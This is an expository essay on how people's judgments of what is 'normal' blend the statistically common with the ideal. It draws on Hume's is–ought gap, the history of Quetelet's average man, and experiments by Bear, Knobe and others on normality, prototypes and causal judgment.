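# How human judgments of what is normal mix the common with the ideal

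## The average, the ideal and the gap between is and ought

People use the word "normal" both for what is common and for what is acceptable, and psychologists and philosophers study how the two meanings affect each other. One question they ask is how much television it is normal for a person to watch in a day. One person might answer by guessing how much most people watch, and another by naming an amount that seems fine. Both have understood the question. If the first says four hours and the second says two, they may not disagree, since the second may also believe that most people watch four.

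Bear and Knobe put this question to one group of participants in *Normality: Part Descriptive, Part Prescriptive* (2017). The mean answer was about three hours, which fell between a second group's estimate of the average and a third group's ideal. Researchers disagree about why. They also disagree about a related finding, that people who learn that a behavior is common often judge it more acceptable, and about whether it is a mistake to do so.

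### Terms

Here, the average is what a person believes is statistically typical. If someone thinks people watch four hours of television a day, their average is four hours, even if a survey would give a different number. The ideal is what a person believes would be best, which for the same person might be two hours. A normality judgment is a person's judgment of what is normal, or of how normal something is. Many behaviors are not measured in amounts such as hours or calories. For those, the counterpart of the average is commonness, which is how widespread a person believes the behavior is.

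"Ideal" can refer to different standards, such as health for the number of calories to eat and, presumably, morality for the number of lies to tell. People also don't always give the morally perfect answer. Bear and Knobe's participants put the ideal number of lies to tell in a week at 2.75 on average, so at least some of them did not say zero.

The word "norm" can refer to a rule or to common behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. These rules typically show up as regularities in behavior that social pressure keeps in place. Two terms help distinguish the behavior from the rule. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, such as eating lunch at their desks in a particular office. An injunctive norm is what most people in a group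 approve or disapprove of. For example, most passengers in a quiet train carriage disapprove of loud phone calls, and would still disapprove if half the carriage started making them.

A moral judgment, unlike either kind of norm, is a person's own verdict that an act is right, wrong or acceptable. A vegetarian at a family barbecue may know both of the group's norms, that most guests eat meat and that most approve of eating it, and still think eating meat is wrong.

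The word "acceptable" can refer to the group's approval or to a person's own judgment, so the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a participant learns that many people read their partner's messages and then rates the behavior as more acceptable than before. The participant may now think better of the act, which would be a change in moral judgment, or may only think that other people will tolerate it, which would be a change in beliefs about an injunctive norm. To find out which has changed, an experimenter has to ask about them separately.

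### What the is–ought gap rules out

The classic warning about moving from what is common to what is right comes from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). At the end of the first section of Book 3, Hume complains that other writers on morality start with statements about God or human affairs that use "is" and "is not", then switch without notice to statements that all use "ought" or "ought not". He wants them to explain how this new relation "can be a deduction from others, which are entirely different ...".

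The complaint ends a longer argument against philosophers who thought that reason alone could discover right and wrong. Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, identifies Samuel Clarke as one of them, and adds John Locke, who conjectured that morality could be demonstrated as mathematics can. Hume answers that the understanding only compares ideas and infers matters of fact, and he argues that neither can reveal vice. When an oak's sapling overtops and destroys the parent tree, the relations are the same as in the murder of a parent. Nobody thinks the sapling guilty, so the guilt cannot consist in the relations. As for matters of fact, if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you find motives, passions, volitions and thoughts, but you do not find the vice until you look into yourself and notice that you disapprove.

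One can reject that theory of morals and still accept the is–ought gap, which is the narrower, logical point that no statement about what is the case entails, by itself, a statement about what ought to be. Someone might argue that because most people in a town keep the extra money when a shopkeeper gives them too much change, it is all right to keep it. The conclusion does not follow without a further premise, such as that whatever most people in the town do is all right. But this premise is already a claim about what is all right, and anyone who doubted the conclusion will doubt the premise too.

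The gap between is and ought separates moral judgments from injunctive norms (what a group approves of) as much as from descriptive norms (what its members do). "Most people in this town approve of keeping the change" still only describes the town. This is one more reason to distinguish the group's approval from the judge's own verdict.

The gap rules out deducing what is right from what is common, but commonness could still be evidence. A full car park outside a restaurant does not entail that the food is good, but it is some evidence that it is. In the same way, the fact that a behavior is common could make it more likely that the behavior is all right without proving it. This reasoning still needs a background belief that connects the common with the right, for instance that people tend to abandon practices that hurt them. That belief can have many exceptions and still be useful. Hume's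 remark does not settle how often commonness is good evidence.

The gap between is and ought also concerns which statements follow from which, not how people think. A person who thinks better of an act after hearing that it is common may not have tried to deduce anything.

### Quetelet's average man and the two meanings of "normal"

"Normal" began as a word for health. According to NYU Press's reference essay *Normal*, it entered the medical sciences in France around 1820, when the anatomist Étienne Geoffroy-Saint-Hilaire applied it to organs that worked closely with the organs around them. French physiologists took up the concept about ten years later. Its opposite was "pathological". In this sense, a normal heart pumps blood as it should, and a doctor can call it normal without knowing how common such hearts are.

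The average came from astronomy. When astronomers measured the same object many times, their results differed slightly, so they treated the mean as the best estimate of the true value and the scatter around it as error. The mathematicians Pierre-Simon Laplace and Carl Friedrich Gauss plotted the distribution of such errors as the bell-shaped curve that statisticians now call the normal curve. Adolphe Quetelet (1796–1874), a Belgian astronomer who became one of the founders of social statistics, applied the method to people. He averaged the traits of a population into a single figure, *l'homme moyen*, the average man. The historian Theodore Porter explains in Cabinet's *The Average* (2004) that this figure took the place of the astronomer's true value, and so became in a way more real than the men and women who made up the distribution.

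If the average is the true value and people's differences from it are errors, it is easy to conclude, as Quetelet did, that people ought to be average. Donnelly, in *Adolphe Quetelet, Social Physics and the Average Men of Science* (2016), quotes him as saying that the average man, once perfectly determined, could be considered "a kind of beauty". Deviations from him would be "deformity and disease", and whatever did not resemble him would be monstrous. Critics at the time derided this, and readers have puzzled over it since.

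Quetelet thought of the average man as having every quality without excess or defect. Treating the average as the ideal in this way makes some sense for qualities where the middle is good. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, gives the example of the body mass index, once called the Quetelet Index, on which a person can be too heavy or too light. But many qualities are not like weight. For example, nobody thinks a person can bully too few students. Even in medicine the average can be bad, since the average heart in a population under enough strain may pump poorly.

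Later in the century Francis Galton, the English statistician who founded the eugenics movement, took the opposite view, treating average intelligence as mediocre and something to improve upon. Quetelet had admired the same statistic, so the admiration could not have been part of the statistic itself. The sociologist Émile Durkheim also separated the average from the ideal. In *Suicide* (1897), he could describe a "normal" rate of suicide without seeming to imply that suicide was good.

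Cowles and Knobe, in *The Average Isn't Normal*, describe this history as a gradual separation of the average from the ideal. In 1800 a scientist in many fields might reasonably have used a value-laden idea of the normal to describe nature. By 1900 most fields had replaced it with a more value-neutral idea of the average, although "normal" kept its evaluative meaning in talk of bodily health. The separation was incomplete, and in 1920 the statistician Karl Pearson was still complaining that the name "normal curve" led people to think all other distributions were somehow abnormal.

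Cowles and Knobe illustrate the neutral practice with television viewing. If four people watched 4, 0.5, 2.5 and 7 hours yesterday, the mean is 3.5 hours. Subtracting the mean from each figure gives 0.5, −3, −1 and 3.5. Dividing these results by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the figures are, which here is about 2.7 hours, gives scores of roughly 0.2, −1.1, −0.4 and 1.3. Statisticians routinely do this and call it "standardizing", or sometimes "normalizing". The calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone thinks watching television is good or bad.

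Cowles and Knobe argue that scientists' seemingly routine practice of comparing an amount with the average is surprising and needs explaining, because people do not ordinarily think this way. In everyday life, they say, people compare an amount with a notion of the normal that is already partly ideal. An ordinary observer may see four hours of television as more than normal, where a scientist sees it as about average. Cowles and Knobe compare the scientist's habit to the way scientists explain mountains without mentioning purposes, even though purposes come to mind so readily that trained scientists fall back on them when they have to answer in a hurry.

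They offer several possible explanations without claiming to have established any of them. The historical ones are the political authority of numbers, a growing distrust of individual judgment, calculating machines, the standard form of the journal article, and the way schools came to teach science. They also suggest why the practice may continue now. Scientists may sometimes override their intuitions, computers do most of the subtracting so nobody has to think about it, and scientists need their work to be accepted by other scientists, many of whom have different values. This last suggestion is the most persuasive, since it would explain how a neutral standard could prevail even if no individual scientist found it natural.

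Their argument depends, however, on a view of ordinary thought that Knobe had already defended with Bear. If ordinary speakers instead have a purely statistical sense of "normal" alongside an evaluative one, then scientists merely adopted a sense that already existed. The history would still be interesting, but the neutrality of the average would be much less surprising.

According to the publisher's description of Cryle and Stephens (2017), *Normality: A Critical Genealogy*, the word "normal" entered ordinary speech only in the middle of the twentieth century, where it came to mean, among other things, an ideal to achieve. Solomon retells one of the book's stories in *A review of "Normality"*. In 1945 a Cleveland newspaper, *The Plain Dealer*, searched for the perfectly average woman and gave the prize to Martha Skidmore, while admitting that she was not precisely average. A newspaper would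 hardly award a prize for being average unless its readers saw the average as something to live up to.

The word "normal", which researchers used in their questions to participants, entered everyday language fairly recently, after earlier use in medicine and statistics. The mixing of average and ideal may therefore be a quirk of one English word. Bear and Knobe saw this problem and ran further studies that did not rely on the word.

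### Three accounts

On the first account, people have a single notion of the normal that blends the average and the ideal. On the second, "normal" has two senses, one statistical and one evaluative, and people switch between them. On the third, people distinguish what is common from what is right, but treat the fact that many people do something as a sign that it is acceptable.

The accounts have more in common than their labels suggest. Bear and Knobe, who defend the first, concede in the newspaper article *Caught in the normalisation trap* that people can understand that something is frequent without thinking it morally acceptable. But they think this takes some discipline, which people usually don't bother to exercise. The accounts disagree about what happens when people don't exercise it.

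One question is whether any individual holds the in-between standard. A mean answer of three hours could come from people who each have a blended standard of three, or from a group in which half took the question one way and said four while the other half took it the other way and said two. Another question is whether the mixture comes from an ambiguous word. If it does, it should mostly disappear once the speaker makes clear which sense is meant. But if the blended notion is the only one people have readily available, it should appear even in judgments where nobody has used the word.

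On the inference account, people treat commonness as a sign of rightness, so they should care why a behavior is common. They should be less impressed by a behavior if they learn that everyone does it because their employer makes them. It is not obvious why people with a single, blended notion of the normal would react the same way. The accounts also differ over what mistake, if any, a person makes in passing from "common" to "right". If "normal" has two senses, the mistake would be equivocation, or switching from one meaning to the other. An inference may be good or bad depending on the evidence for it. If people have a single blended notion, it is harder to say where the mistake would be, because they never had two separate ideas to pass between.

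## The view that people hold one mixed notion of normality

Bear and Knobe think that people have a mixed notion of normality, which the two call "undifferentiated", in addition to their notions of the average and the ideal. On this view, someone who says that three hours of television a day is normal is applying a separate standard, shaped by their beliefs about both the average amount and the ideal amount. They need not mean that most people watch three hours, or that three hours would be best.

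The view predicts that a person's judgment of what is normal should change when their belief about either the average or the ideal changes. If you come to think that other people watch more television than you had supposed, or that watching more would do no harm, a larger amount should start to seem normal. A stronger prediction is that the normal amount should lie between the average and the ideal. That would follow if nothing else affected the judgment.

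The philosopher Tomasz Wysocki had already found some evidence for the weaker prediction. Participants read about a college student with strong political opinions and rated how normal, common and good those opinions were. They rated the opinions as more normal when they thought them more common or better. In a later experiment, reported in *Normality: a Two-Faced Concept*, varying how frequent and how good something was also changed how normal people judged it to be.

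### Twenty everyday amounts

Bear and Knobe's first study covered 20 quantities, from the calories a person eats in a day to the percentage of students who cheat on an exam. The researchers recruited 92 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. For each quantity, one group gave the average amount, another the ideal amount and the third the normal amount. Since each person answered only one kind of question, nobody could have picked a normal amount between their own earlier answers for the average and the ideal. But the study can only compare group means, so it doesn't show whether each person mixes the average and the ideal or whether the mixture appears only in the group mean.

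To see how far the normal amount lies from the average toward the ideal, divide the distance between the average and the normal by the distance between the average and the ideal:

share = (average − normal) / (average − ideal)

For television this is (4.00 − 3.03) / (4.00 − 2.34), or 0.97 / 1.66, which is 58%. A share of 0% would mean that the normal amount was the same as the average, and 100% would mean that it was the same as the ideal. A negative share means that the average lay between the normal amount and the ideal. The table gives the share for 11 of the 20 quantities.

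| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International conflicts in a decade | 19.30 | 1.59 | 4.82 | 82% |
| Lies told in a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 | 74% |
| Hours of exercise in a week | 5.37 | 7.31 | 6.77 | 72% |
| Hours of television in a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 | 58% |
| Servings of vegetables in a month | 34.81 | 67.67 | 51.97 | 52% |
| Calories in a day | 2,159 | 1,758 | 2,063 | 24% |
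| Percentage of middle school students bullied | 27.59 | 2.31 | 27.26 | 1% |
| Books read in a year | 10.07 | 26.15 | 9.90 | −1% |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.78 | 3.97 | 18.47 | −5% |
| Romantic partners in a lifetime | 8.04 | 4.25 | 8.47 | −11% |
| Times cleaning the home in a month | 5.57 | 6.75 | 4.72 | −72% |

The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities, or 70%. Bear and Knobe would expect a third by chance, since a number can fall between two others, below both or above both. This benchmark is rough because the three positions need not be equally likely, but 70% is well above it.

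The researchers chose quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ. This was reasonable, since a mixed notion and a purely statistical one predict the same answer when people think the average amount is ideal. But because of this choice, the 70% figure is not an estimate of how often the normal amount falls between the average and the ideal in everyday life. The researchers were also wrong about one quantity, the number of times people call their parents in a month. Participants put both the average and the ideal at about six, and the normal number lower than either.

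In the other five exceptions, the normal amount lay beyond the average. Some of these gaps are tiny. The doctor's extra 0.69 minutes, for example, is a difference between two groups of about 30 people and could easily be noise. But when Bear and Knobe repeated the study with Samantha Bensinger and a larger sample, in unpublished work, three of the six exceptions recurred. They conclude that the normal is probably not just a weighted mix of the average and the ideal, and that some other factor also affects it.

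Bullying barely counts as one of the 14 successes. The ideal moved the normal amount of bullying by 1% of the distance, compared with 58% for television, although most people presumably disapprove of bullying far more. So the strength of people's disapproval doesn't determine the share.

Bear and Knobe also ran a regression to find which weighting of the average and the ideal best predicts the normal. They first converted all the amounts to logarithms, so that the analysis would compare ratios and calories, measured in thousands, would not swamp quantities measured in hours. The average alone accounted for 93% of the variation in normal amounts. A high figure is expected, because any sensible answer will be in the thousands for calories and in single digits for hours of television. Adding the ideal raised the figure to 96%, accounting for about half of the remaining variation. The standardized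 weights were 0.70 for the average and 0.33 for the ideal.

Adding a predictor nearly always improves a model's fit at least a little, so the researchers checked whether the ideal was worth including. They used the corrected Akaike Information Criterion, a score that falls as fit improves and rises as terms are added, so lower is better. Including the ideal lowered the score from 29.18 to 17.99. Raising e to half that gap of 11.19, the usual way to interpret it, gives about 269, which means the data support the model with the ideal about 269 times as strongly as the model without it. This is strong evidence against a notion based on the average alone, though it doesn't show that the better of the two models is right.

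An earlier report of the same results, Bear and Knobe (2015), in *Folk Judgments of Normality*, expressed the mixture with a single weight:

N = bI + (1 − b)A

Here N is the normal, I the ideal, A the average and b the weight on the ideal. The estimate of b was between 0.18 and 0.39, so the average counted for more than the ideal. The choice of scale matters, because the share for lies falls from 74% to 49% if we calculate shares from logarithms.

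People might also produce intermediate answers without thinking about ideals. They may take "average" to be the mean, which a few heavy viewers or habitual liars pull upward, and "normal" to be the most common amount, which would then be lower. Since the ideal amounts of television and lying are also lower than the average, a person with purely statistical notions could give a "normal" amount on the ideal side of the average. Bear and Knobe mention the median and the mode as possible further influences. Their results provide only a weak test of this explanation, because the ideal was higher than the average for just four of the quantities, and those four split evenly. The normal amounts of exercise and vegetables were higher than the average, which the explanation would not predict if a few very active people and keen vegetable eaters pull those means up too. The normal amounts for books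 and cleaning were lower than the average, as the explanation would predict.

### "Large" and "small"

Bear and Knobe also examined judgments that did not use the word "normal", starting with gradable adjectives such as "large", "hot" and "loud". Calling something large means that its size is above some standard, which depends on the kind of thing it is. A large beetle is much smaller than a small planet. Beliefs about typical sizes help set the standard, but values may also matter. In an earlier study, Paul Egré and Florian Cova told participants that half the children in a fire died and half survived. Participants were more willing to agree that many children died than that many survived.

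Bear and Knobe hypothesized that people decide whether an amount is large by comparing it with what is normal. They asked 101 new participants about the same 20 quantities. Each participant saw one amount per quantity, such as five hours of television a day, and rated it from "very small" to "very large". The researchers fitted a line through the ratings for each quantity to find the amount that people would call neither small nor large.

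For television this standard was 3.83 hours, so the average of four hours counted as slightly large. As before, 14 of the 20 standards fell between the average and the ideal. But the ideal had very little influence, with a weight of 0.04 against 0.97 for the average. The evidence favored including the ideal by a factor of only about four, and the proportion of standards on the ideal side of the average was not reliably above half.

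The standards also differ from the first study's normal amounts, which is a problem for the hypothesis. Participants in the first study said it was normal to tell about 8 lies a week. The standard for a large number of lies was about 23, close to the average, so a person who told 15 lies would tell nearly twice the normal number without telling a large number. If people decided what is large by comparing it with what is normal, the two figures ought to be much closer.

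The amounts the researchers asked about may explain some of this. The amounts ranged from half the average to one and a half times the average, and the researchers acknowledge that centering the range on the average could have weakened the effect of the ideal. In the 2015 version, Bear and Knobe usually centered the range between the average and the ideal. The weight on the ideal in that version was 0.23, and the standard for television was 3.15 hours. However, if the choice of amounts pulls the standard toward the middle of the range, the 2015 design would have produced intermediate standards by itself. It is not obvious how the choice of amounts could do this when each participant saw only one amount per quantity. When Bear and Knobe shuffled the later study's answers at random 100 times, they never got an effect of the ideal as large as the real one, so that small effect is probably genuine,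 though its size is uncertain.

### Good examples of a category

The third study was about prototypes. Psychologists have long known that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A 35-year-old barista whose daughter has children is a grandmother, but most people would think of someone older first. Much of the research explains this by statistical factors, such as how closely a member resembles the rest of the category.

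In 1985 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou found that ideals also matter. Participants rated how similar each member of a category was to the other members, how often it came up as a member, how familiar it was, and how well it served a goal connected with the category. For clothing, the goal question was how necessary it was to wear the item. The goal ratings helped predict which items people considered good examples, even alongside the other factors. Bear and Knobe's 2015 paper cites later work by Kim and Murphy as a caution about this finding.

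For their own test, Bear and Knobe wrote six descriptions for each of eight categories, including teachers, salads, hospitals and cars. Some of the 48 descriptions were of typical examples and some were of excellent ones. One teacher knew the material but was dull, while another captivated students and got them into good colleges. Of 542 participants, some rated how average each example was and others rated how ideal it was. The rest rated to what extent it was a "good", "paradigmatic" or "prototypical" example, and the researchers averaged these three ratings into one score.

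Both the average and the ideal predicted the score, with weights of 0.52 and 0.39. The average alone accounted for half the variation, and adding the ideal raised this to 87%. This improvement was much larger than in the studies of amounts, and it held in all eight categories. The grandmother whom participants rated most average enjoyed baking and loved her grandchildren but was sometimes grumpy. They gave a higher overall score to a less average grandmother, who was always pleasant and told stories while she knitted.

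But "good example" is an odd phrase to use here, because "good" can easily mean good of its kind. The captivating teacher scored 6.67 out of 7 as a good example of a teacher and 3.09 as a prototypical one. The dull teacher scored 3.30 and 4.78. The two grandmothers were nearly level on "prototypical", at 5.45 and 5.50, so the pleasant one scored higher overall because of the other two questions. Fitting the same kind of model to the published ratings for "prototypical" alone gives a weight of about 0.8 for the average and 0.2 for the ideal, so the ideal still matters, but only about half as much as it does for the combined score.

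### An invented hunting tool

Participants in all these studies brought their own beliefs about what was average and ideal, and those beliefs could correlate with judgments of normality without causing them. Bear and Knobe therefore invented a hunting tool, the "stagnar", and set which lengths were common and which were best.

Each of 302 participants saw pictures of 100 stagnars, for one second per picture. Half the participants saw mostly short stagnars and half saw mostly long ones. A letter grade beside each picture showed how good that stagnar was for hunting. The researchers chose the best length at random for each participant, so it could be common or rare. Stagnars close to that length got an A, and those further away got lower grades. Afterwards, some participants moved a slider to make a stagnar of normal length, and the others made one of average length.

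The average and the ideal both affected the length people judged normal, with weights of 0.23 and 0.32 respectively. Because the researchers assigned the best length at random, it must have caused the difference in judgments. This also resolves the worry that "normal" just means the most common amount, because the most common length had no connection with the best one.

Bad memory for the average can't explain the result for "normal". The study included the group who made an average stagnar to test this explanation. If the A grades had made some lengths more memorable, so that participants misjudged what was typical, this group's answers should also have shifted toward the ideal. They shifted slightly away from it, with a weight of −0.17, so people who had learned that long stagnars were best made a slightly shorter average one.

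It also follows that participants could report the average without mixing in the ideal when asked for the average. The mixed-notion view allows for this because it does not deny that people also have separate notions of the average and the ideal.

The experiment shows that ideals can influence judgments of what is normal, but not that they largely determine them. The average and the ideal together accounted for only about 15% of the variation in the lengths that participants chose, and fewer than half of the answers (47%) were intermediate. Many participants may have been guessing, since they saw each of the 100 similar pictures for only one second.

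A companion experiment used "large" and "small" with 385 participants and found weights of 0.37 for the average and 0.21 for the ideal. Bear and Knobe had checked their data after 150 participants, found no significant effect of the ideal, and recruited more. Adding participants until a result appears produces false positives more often than the usual 5% of the time. They disclosed what they had done and calculated a corrected false-positive risk, which can never be below 5% and in this case was barely above it. The result is therefore fairly credible, but less so than if they had fixed the sample size in advance.

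In the 2015 version of this experiment, the ideal counted for much more than the average (0.65 against 0.19). Bear and Knobe showed 200 participants only ten stagnars, each with a green bar beneath it marking the best length, whereas the later participants had to work out the best length from letter grades. People therefore seem to mix the average and the ideal in proportions that depend on how easy the ideal is to see.

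### What comes to mind

If the mixed notion is as basic as Bear and Knobe think, it should also appear when people aren't judging anything. In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) asked participants for the first number they thought of. In one experiment, they invented a hobby called "flubbing" and showed 400 people how many minutes each of 100 others had flubbed that week, with a health grade for each amount. Everyone saw the same amounts of time, but some participants learned that flubbing was healthy and more was better, while others learned that anything beyond a few minutes was dangerous.

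The first number that came to mind averaged 34 minutes when flubbing was unhealthy and 60 when it was healthy. Participants' estimates of the average also moved toward the ideal, from 41 minutes to 49, the opposite of what happened with the stagnars. They gave these estimates after saying what came to mind, so the first answer may have influenced the second. Even so, the ideal moved the first number about three times as far as it moved the estimates.

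Bear and colleagues then compared two models of how frequency and goodness might combine. One added them, so that an amount could come to mind because it was common or because it was good. The other multiplied them, so that an amount had to be both reasonably common and reasonably good. Suppose one amount scores 0.9 for frequency and 0.1 for goodness, and another scores 0.5 for both. Adding gives 1.0 for each. Multiplying gives 0.09 and 0.25, so the second amount is much more likely to come to mind. The multiplicative model fit the answers better, even though the additive model had two more adjustable parameters.

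This could help explain why the ideal counts for more in some cases than in others. If frequency and goodness both follow bell curves, their product peaks between the two, closer to the peak of the narrower curve. If frequency peaks at four hours of television and goodness at two, curves of equal width put the product's peak at three hours. If the goodness curve is twice as wide, because people don't much mind departures from the ideal, the peak moves to 3.6. But because the product always peaks between the other two peaks, it can't explain the quantities for which the normal lay beyond the average. It also doesn't help explain the bullying result, since people presumably do mind departures from that ideal.

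Bear and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 101 people to check whether any extra information about the amounts would have had the same effect as information about how good they were. They told one group how healthy each amount of flubbing was and the other at what altitude people had flubbed for that long. The health group's first number was lower, 35 minutes compared with 41, as expected if the unhealthiness of long sessions mattered. The difference was barely statistically significant. The researchers later found a similar mixture in a visual task.

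*The Development of the "First Thing That Comes to Mind"* extends this work to 397 children aged four to nine and 189 adults. In one task, about another invented tool, the children leaned toward the better tools whichever question they were asked. The adults did so when they said what came to mind first, but ignored quality when asked for a tool picked at random. This again suggests that adults mix the common and the good by default but can separate them when the task calls for it.

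It is less clear whether these two factors, how common something is and how much people value it, fully explain what comes to mind. Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind?* (2023) describes research in the journal *Cognition* suggesting that they do not, even when people think of what to have for dinner. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues argue from nine experiments with 3,972 people that the value that brings an option to mind is not the value people use when they choose. If they are right, the "good" that affects which number occurs to someone may not be what the same person would call ideal after thinking about it. The mixture in what comes to mind would then differ from the one in judgments of what is normal.

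### Which event people call the cause

Bear and Knobe took the idea of a mixed notion partly from research on causes. An event usually depends on many things. A fire needs oxygen as well as a spark, but people call the spark the cause. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, argue that such choices depend on what is normal. When something abnormal happens, people imagine what would have followed if something more normal had happened instead. If the outcome would have been different, they call the abnormal event the cause. They seldom imagine replacing a normal event with an abnormal one, so they rarely see normal events as causes.

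In one of their examples, administrative assistants are allowed to take pens from a receptionist's desk and professors are not, but in practice both do. One morning an assistant and a Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Participants rated how much they agreed that each person caused the problem, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.2 for Professor Smith and 2.8 for the assistant. The problem depended equally on both of them, and both groups typically took pens, so the clear difference is that the professor was breaking a rule.

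Other researchers had found that people are also more inclined to call an event a cause when it is statistically unusual. Hitchcock and Knobe propose that rarity and wrongness influence causal judgments together, through a single overall degree of normality that people give each possibility. They write that it is "not merely a sort of pun" that we use the same word for statistical and prescriptive norms.

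Participants may have been saying whom they blamed, so Hitchcock and Knobe surveyed 3,422 people using cases without blame. In one, a machine short-circuits when a black wire and a red wire touch the battery together, and only the black wire is supposed to touch it. Participants agreed more that the red wire caused the short circuit (4.9) than that the black wire did (2.7). In another, a doctor breaks hospital policy by approving a drug, and the patient recovers. Participants rated the doctor's decision higher as a cause of the recovery (3.9) than the pharmacist's routine approval (2.5), though they did not really agree that either was the cause. The more than 300 respondents who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy showed the same pattern.

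The basic finding has held up well. In *Causation, Norms, and Omissions*, Clarke, Shepherd and colleagues asked 587 people about a collision between Rachel, who drove through a red light, and Greta, who had a green one. They asked only whether each driver's conduct was "one of the causes", so participants did not have to choose between them. Agreement still averaged 5.96 for Rachel and 3.30 for Greta. Reminding participants that the collision had many causes made no difference, and neither did pointing out that it would not have happened if Greta had stopped. A second experiment with 197 people gave similar results.

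The meaning of the finding is less certain. About 38% of participants agreed at least slightly that Greta was one of the causes, so many people may have a concept of cause that does not depend on norms. Others may have thought Greta's driving was a cause but considered it misleading to say so, because calling someone a cause can sound like an accusation. Clarke and colleagues could not test this. They also note that we can say a wire is "to blame" for a short circuit, which makes it a weaker example of a case without blame. The patient's recovery is harder to explain this way, since nobody is to blame for a recovery.

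Even if norms do affect people's concept of cause, these experiments don't show that a single degree of normality is responsible. Participants judged causes, not how normal anything was. Rarity and rule-breaking could draw attention to an event for separate reasons and have similar effects. The idea of a single degree of normality has nevertheless become influential. Quillien, Icard and De Brigard describe newer models of causal judgment that assume people imagine alternatives in proportion to how normal they seem.

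### From several effects to one notion

The argument for the mixed-notion view rests on all these findings together. The average and the ideal both affect how people use "normal", what they call large, which examples they find typical, what comes to mind and perhaps what they call a cause. One could explain each finding separately, but a single mixed notion would explain them all. In the abstract for a January 2026 lecture, Knobe adds people's ideas of disease and of innate traits to the list (Bauer 2026, *Talk*, on the Experimental Philosophy Blog).

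This is a good reason to take the view seriously, but the effects are less alike than they seem when listed together. In the two studies that used the same 20 quantities, the ideal had a considerable effect on judgments of what is normal and almost none on judgments of what is large. A single notion could still underlie both kinds of judgment if other factors affect them differently. But the more of these factors the view has to add, the less its simplicity counts in its favor.

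Even a consistent pattern would not show that people have a separate notion of the normal. They might represent only the average and the ideal, and combine the two whenever a question calls for it. Bear and Knobe admit that their studies don't rule this out, but they think it unlikely because people use words such as "normal" and "weird" far more often than "average" and "atypical", and it would be surprising if people had to work out something so familiar from scratch each time. This is not a strong reason, since people also work out other familiar things each time, such as whether a car is too close.

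Hitchcock and Knobe suggest how a separate, mixed notion could have come about. What people usually do is often a rough guide to what is good, and vice versa. A single representation that serves both purposes fairly well could save effort. On this account, a person could have a mixed notion today because inferring one from the other has often worked in the past. The mixed-notion and inference accounts would then be less opposed than they first appear.

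Bear and Knobe argue that people can learn what is normal directly. For example, the television comedy *Modern Family* might lead viewers to see homosexuality as more normal without changing their beliefs about how common or desirable it is. If that happens, something other than their ideas of the average and the ideal must have changed. Bear and Knobe offer this as an illustration and did not test it. An experimenter would have to change what people think is normal and show that their other two beliefs stayed the same.

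## The view that "normal" has two separate senses

Much of the evidence for a mixed notion of normality comes from surveys that used the word "normal". On the two-senses view, some respondents took the word to mean "usual" and others took it to mean "all right", and the average fell in between because it combined both groups' answers.

### Sentences that seem to need two senses

The main reason to believe "normal" has two senses is that some claims about what is normal depend entirely on frequency, while others barely depend on it. Bebb (2021), in *A New Normal for Accounts of Causation*, gives examples of both, although he rejects the view they support. Whether rain is normal in the Amazon rainforest depends on how often it rains there. But if most people turned out to lie to their partners, someone could still reasonably insist that doing so isn't normal.

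Many similar cases come from biology. *The Explanatory Link Account of Normality* discusses sentences such as "dogs have four legs" and "hearts pump blood", which stay true if we add "normally". Most walnuts never become trees, yet a walnut normally grows into a walnut tree. Dogs would still normally have four legs if most living dogs had lost a leg. These claims also seem to imply a standard, since a heart that doesn't pump blood has failed at something. If people's only concept of normal were a blend of the average and the ideal, you might expect the claim about walnuts to weaken as more walnuts rotted, but it doesn't obviously do so.

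However, a three-legged dog has done nothing wrong, so "normal" may not mean the same thing here as it does in the sentence about lying. Bebb notes that, besides the statistical and evaluative senses, philosophers have proposed one for what is typical of a kind and another for what serves a thing's function. If every difference in use counts as a new sense, "normal" may have four senses instead of two.

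"Dogs have four legs" is a generic, a sentence that describes a kind of thing without specifying how many members it applies to. Some generics are openly normative. Knobe (2024), in *In What Sense are Generics Normative?*, imagines someone who sees a teacher insulting a student and says, "A teacher tries to help her students." The speaker means that teachers should do this, not that they generally do, so pointing out that many teachers are unkind would not refute the claim.

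The sentence also doesn't just mean that teachers should help their students. You might think a certain teacher should have better taste in music, but you wouldn't express this by saying "A teacher has good taste in music." Knobe suggests that such generics are about the characteristic ideals of being a teacher, but he admits he doesn't know exactly what those ideals are.

The sentence about teachers can also simply report what teachers usually do, so it seems to have both a statistical reading and a normative one, with no obvious blending. This gives the two-senses view some support, but the sentence doesn't contain the word "normal", so an ambiguity in that word can't fully explain the two readings. The example also raises a doubt about the surveys, because if being a normal teacher involves only the ideals of teaching, asking people what would be best may not measure the standard they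 use.

### Bebb's case against a second sense

In *Why we should not assume that ‘normal’ is ambiguous*, Bebb (2023) relies on the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that we shouldn't give a word more senses than we have to. A word can have many uses and still have one meaning. For example, a bus is large for a road vehicle but not for a human-made object. It may also be too large for a tunnel because of its height, even though a longer and wider train would fit. The comparison and the relevant dimension change, but "large" still means something like "of considerable size". In his thesis, Bebb proposes that "normal" likewise has one meaning with two dimensions, closeness to the average and closeness to the ideal, and that context determines how much each one counts.

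One way linguists tell ambiguous words from flexible ones like "large" is to look at their opposites. "Light" is the opposite of both "dark" and "heavy", which suggests that it has two meanings. "Normal" contrasts with "unusual" in some sentences and with "defective" in others. But having several opposites doesn't prove that a word has several senses, since a box that isn't large may be short, narrow or shallow.

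You can also check whether a speaker can apply a word to something and deny that it applies in the same sentence. "Lying about your age is normal, but it isn't normal" is at least intelligible with the right emphasis. But so is "she's tall, but she isn't tall", if the speaker is comparing her first with people in general and then with basketball players. The two-senses view predicts the result for "normal", but a single flexible meaning would explain it equally well.

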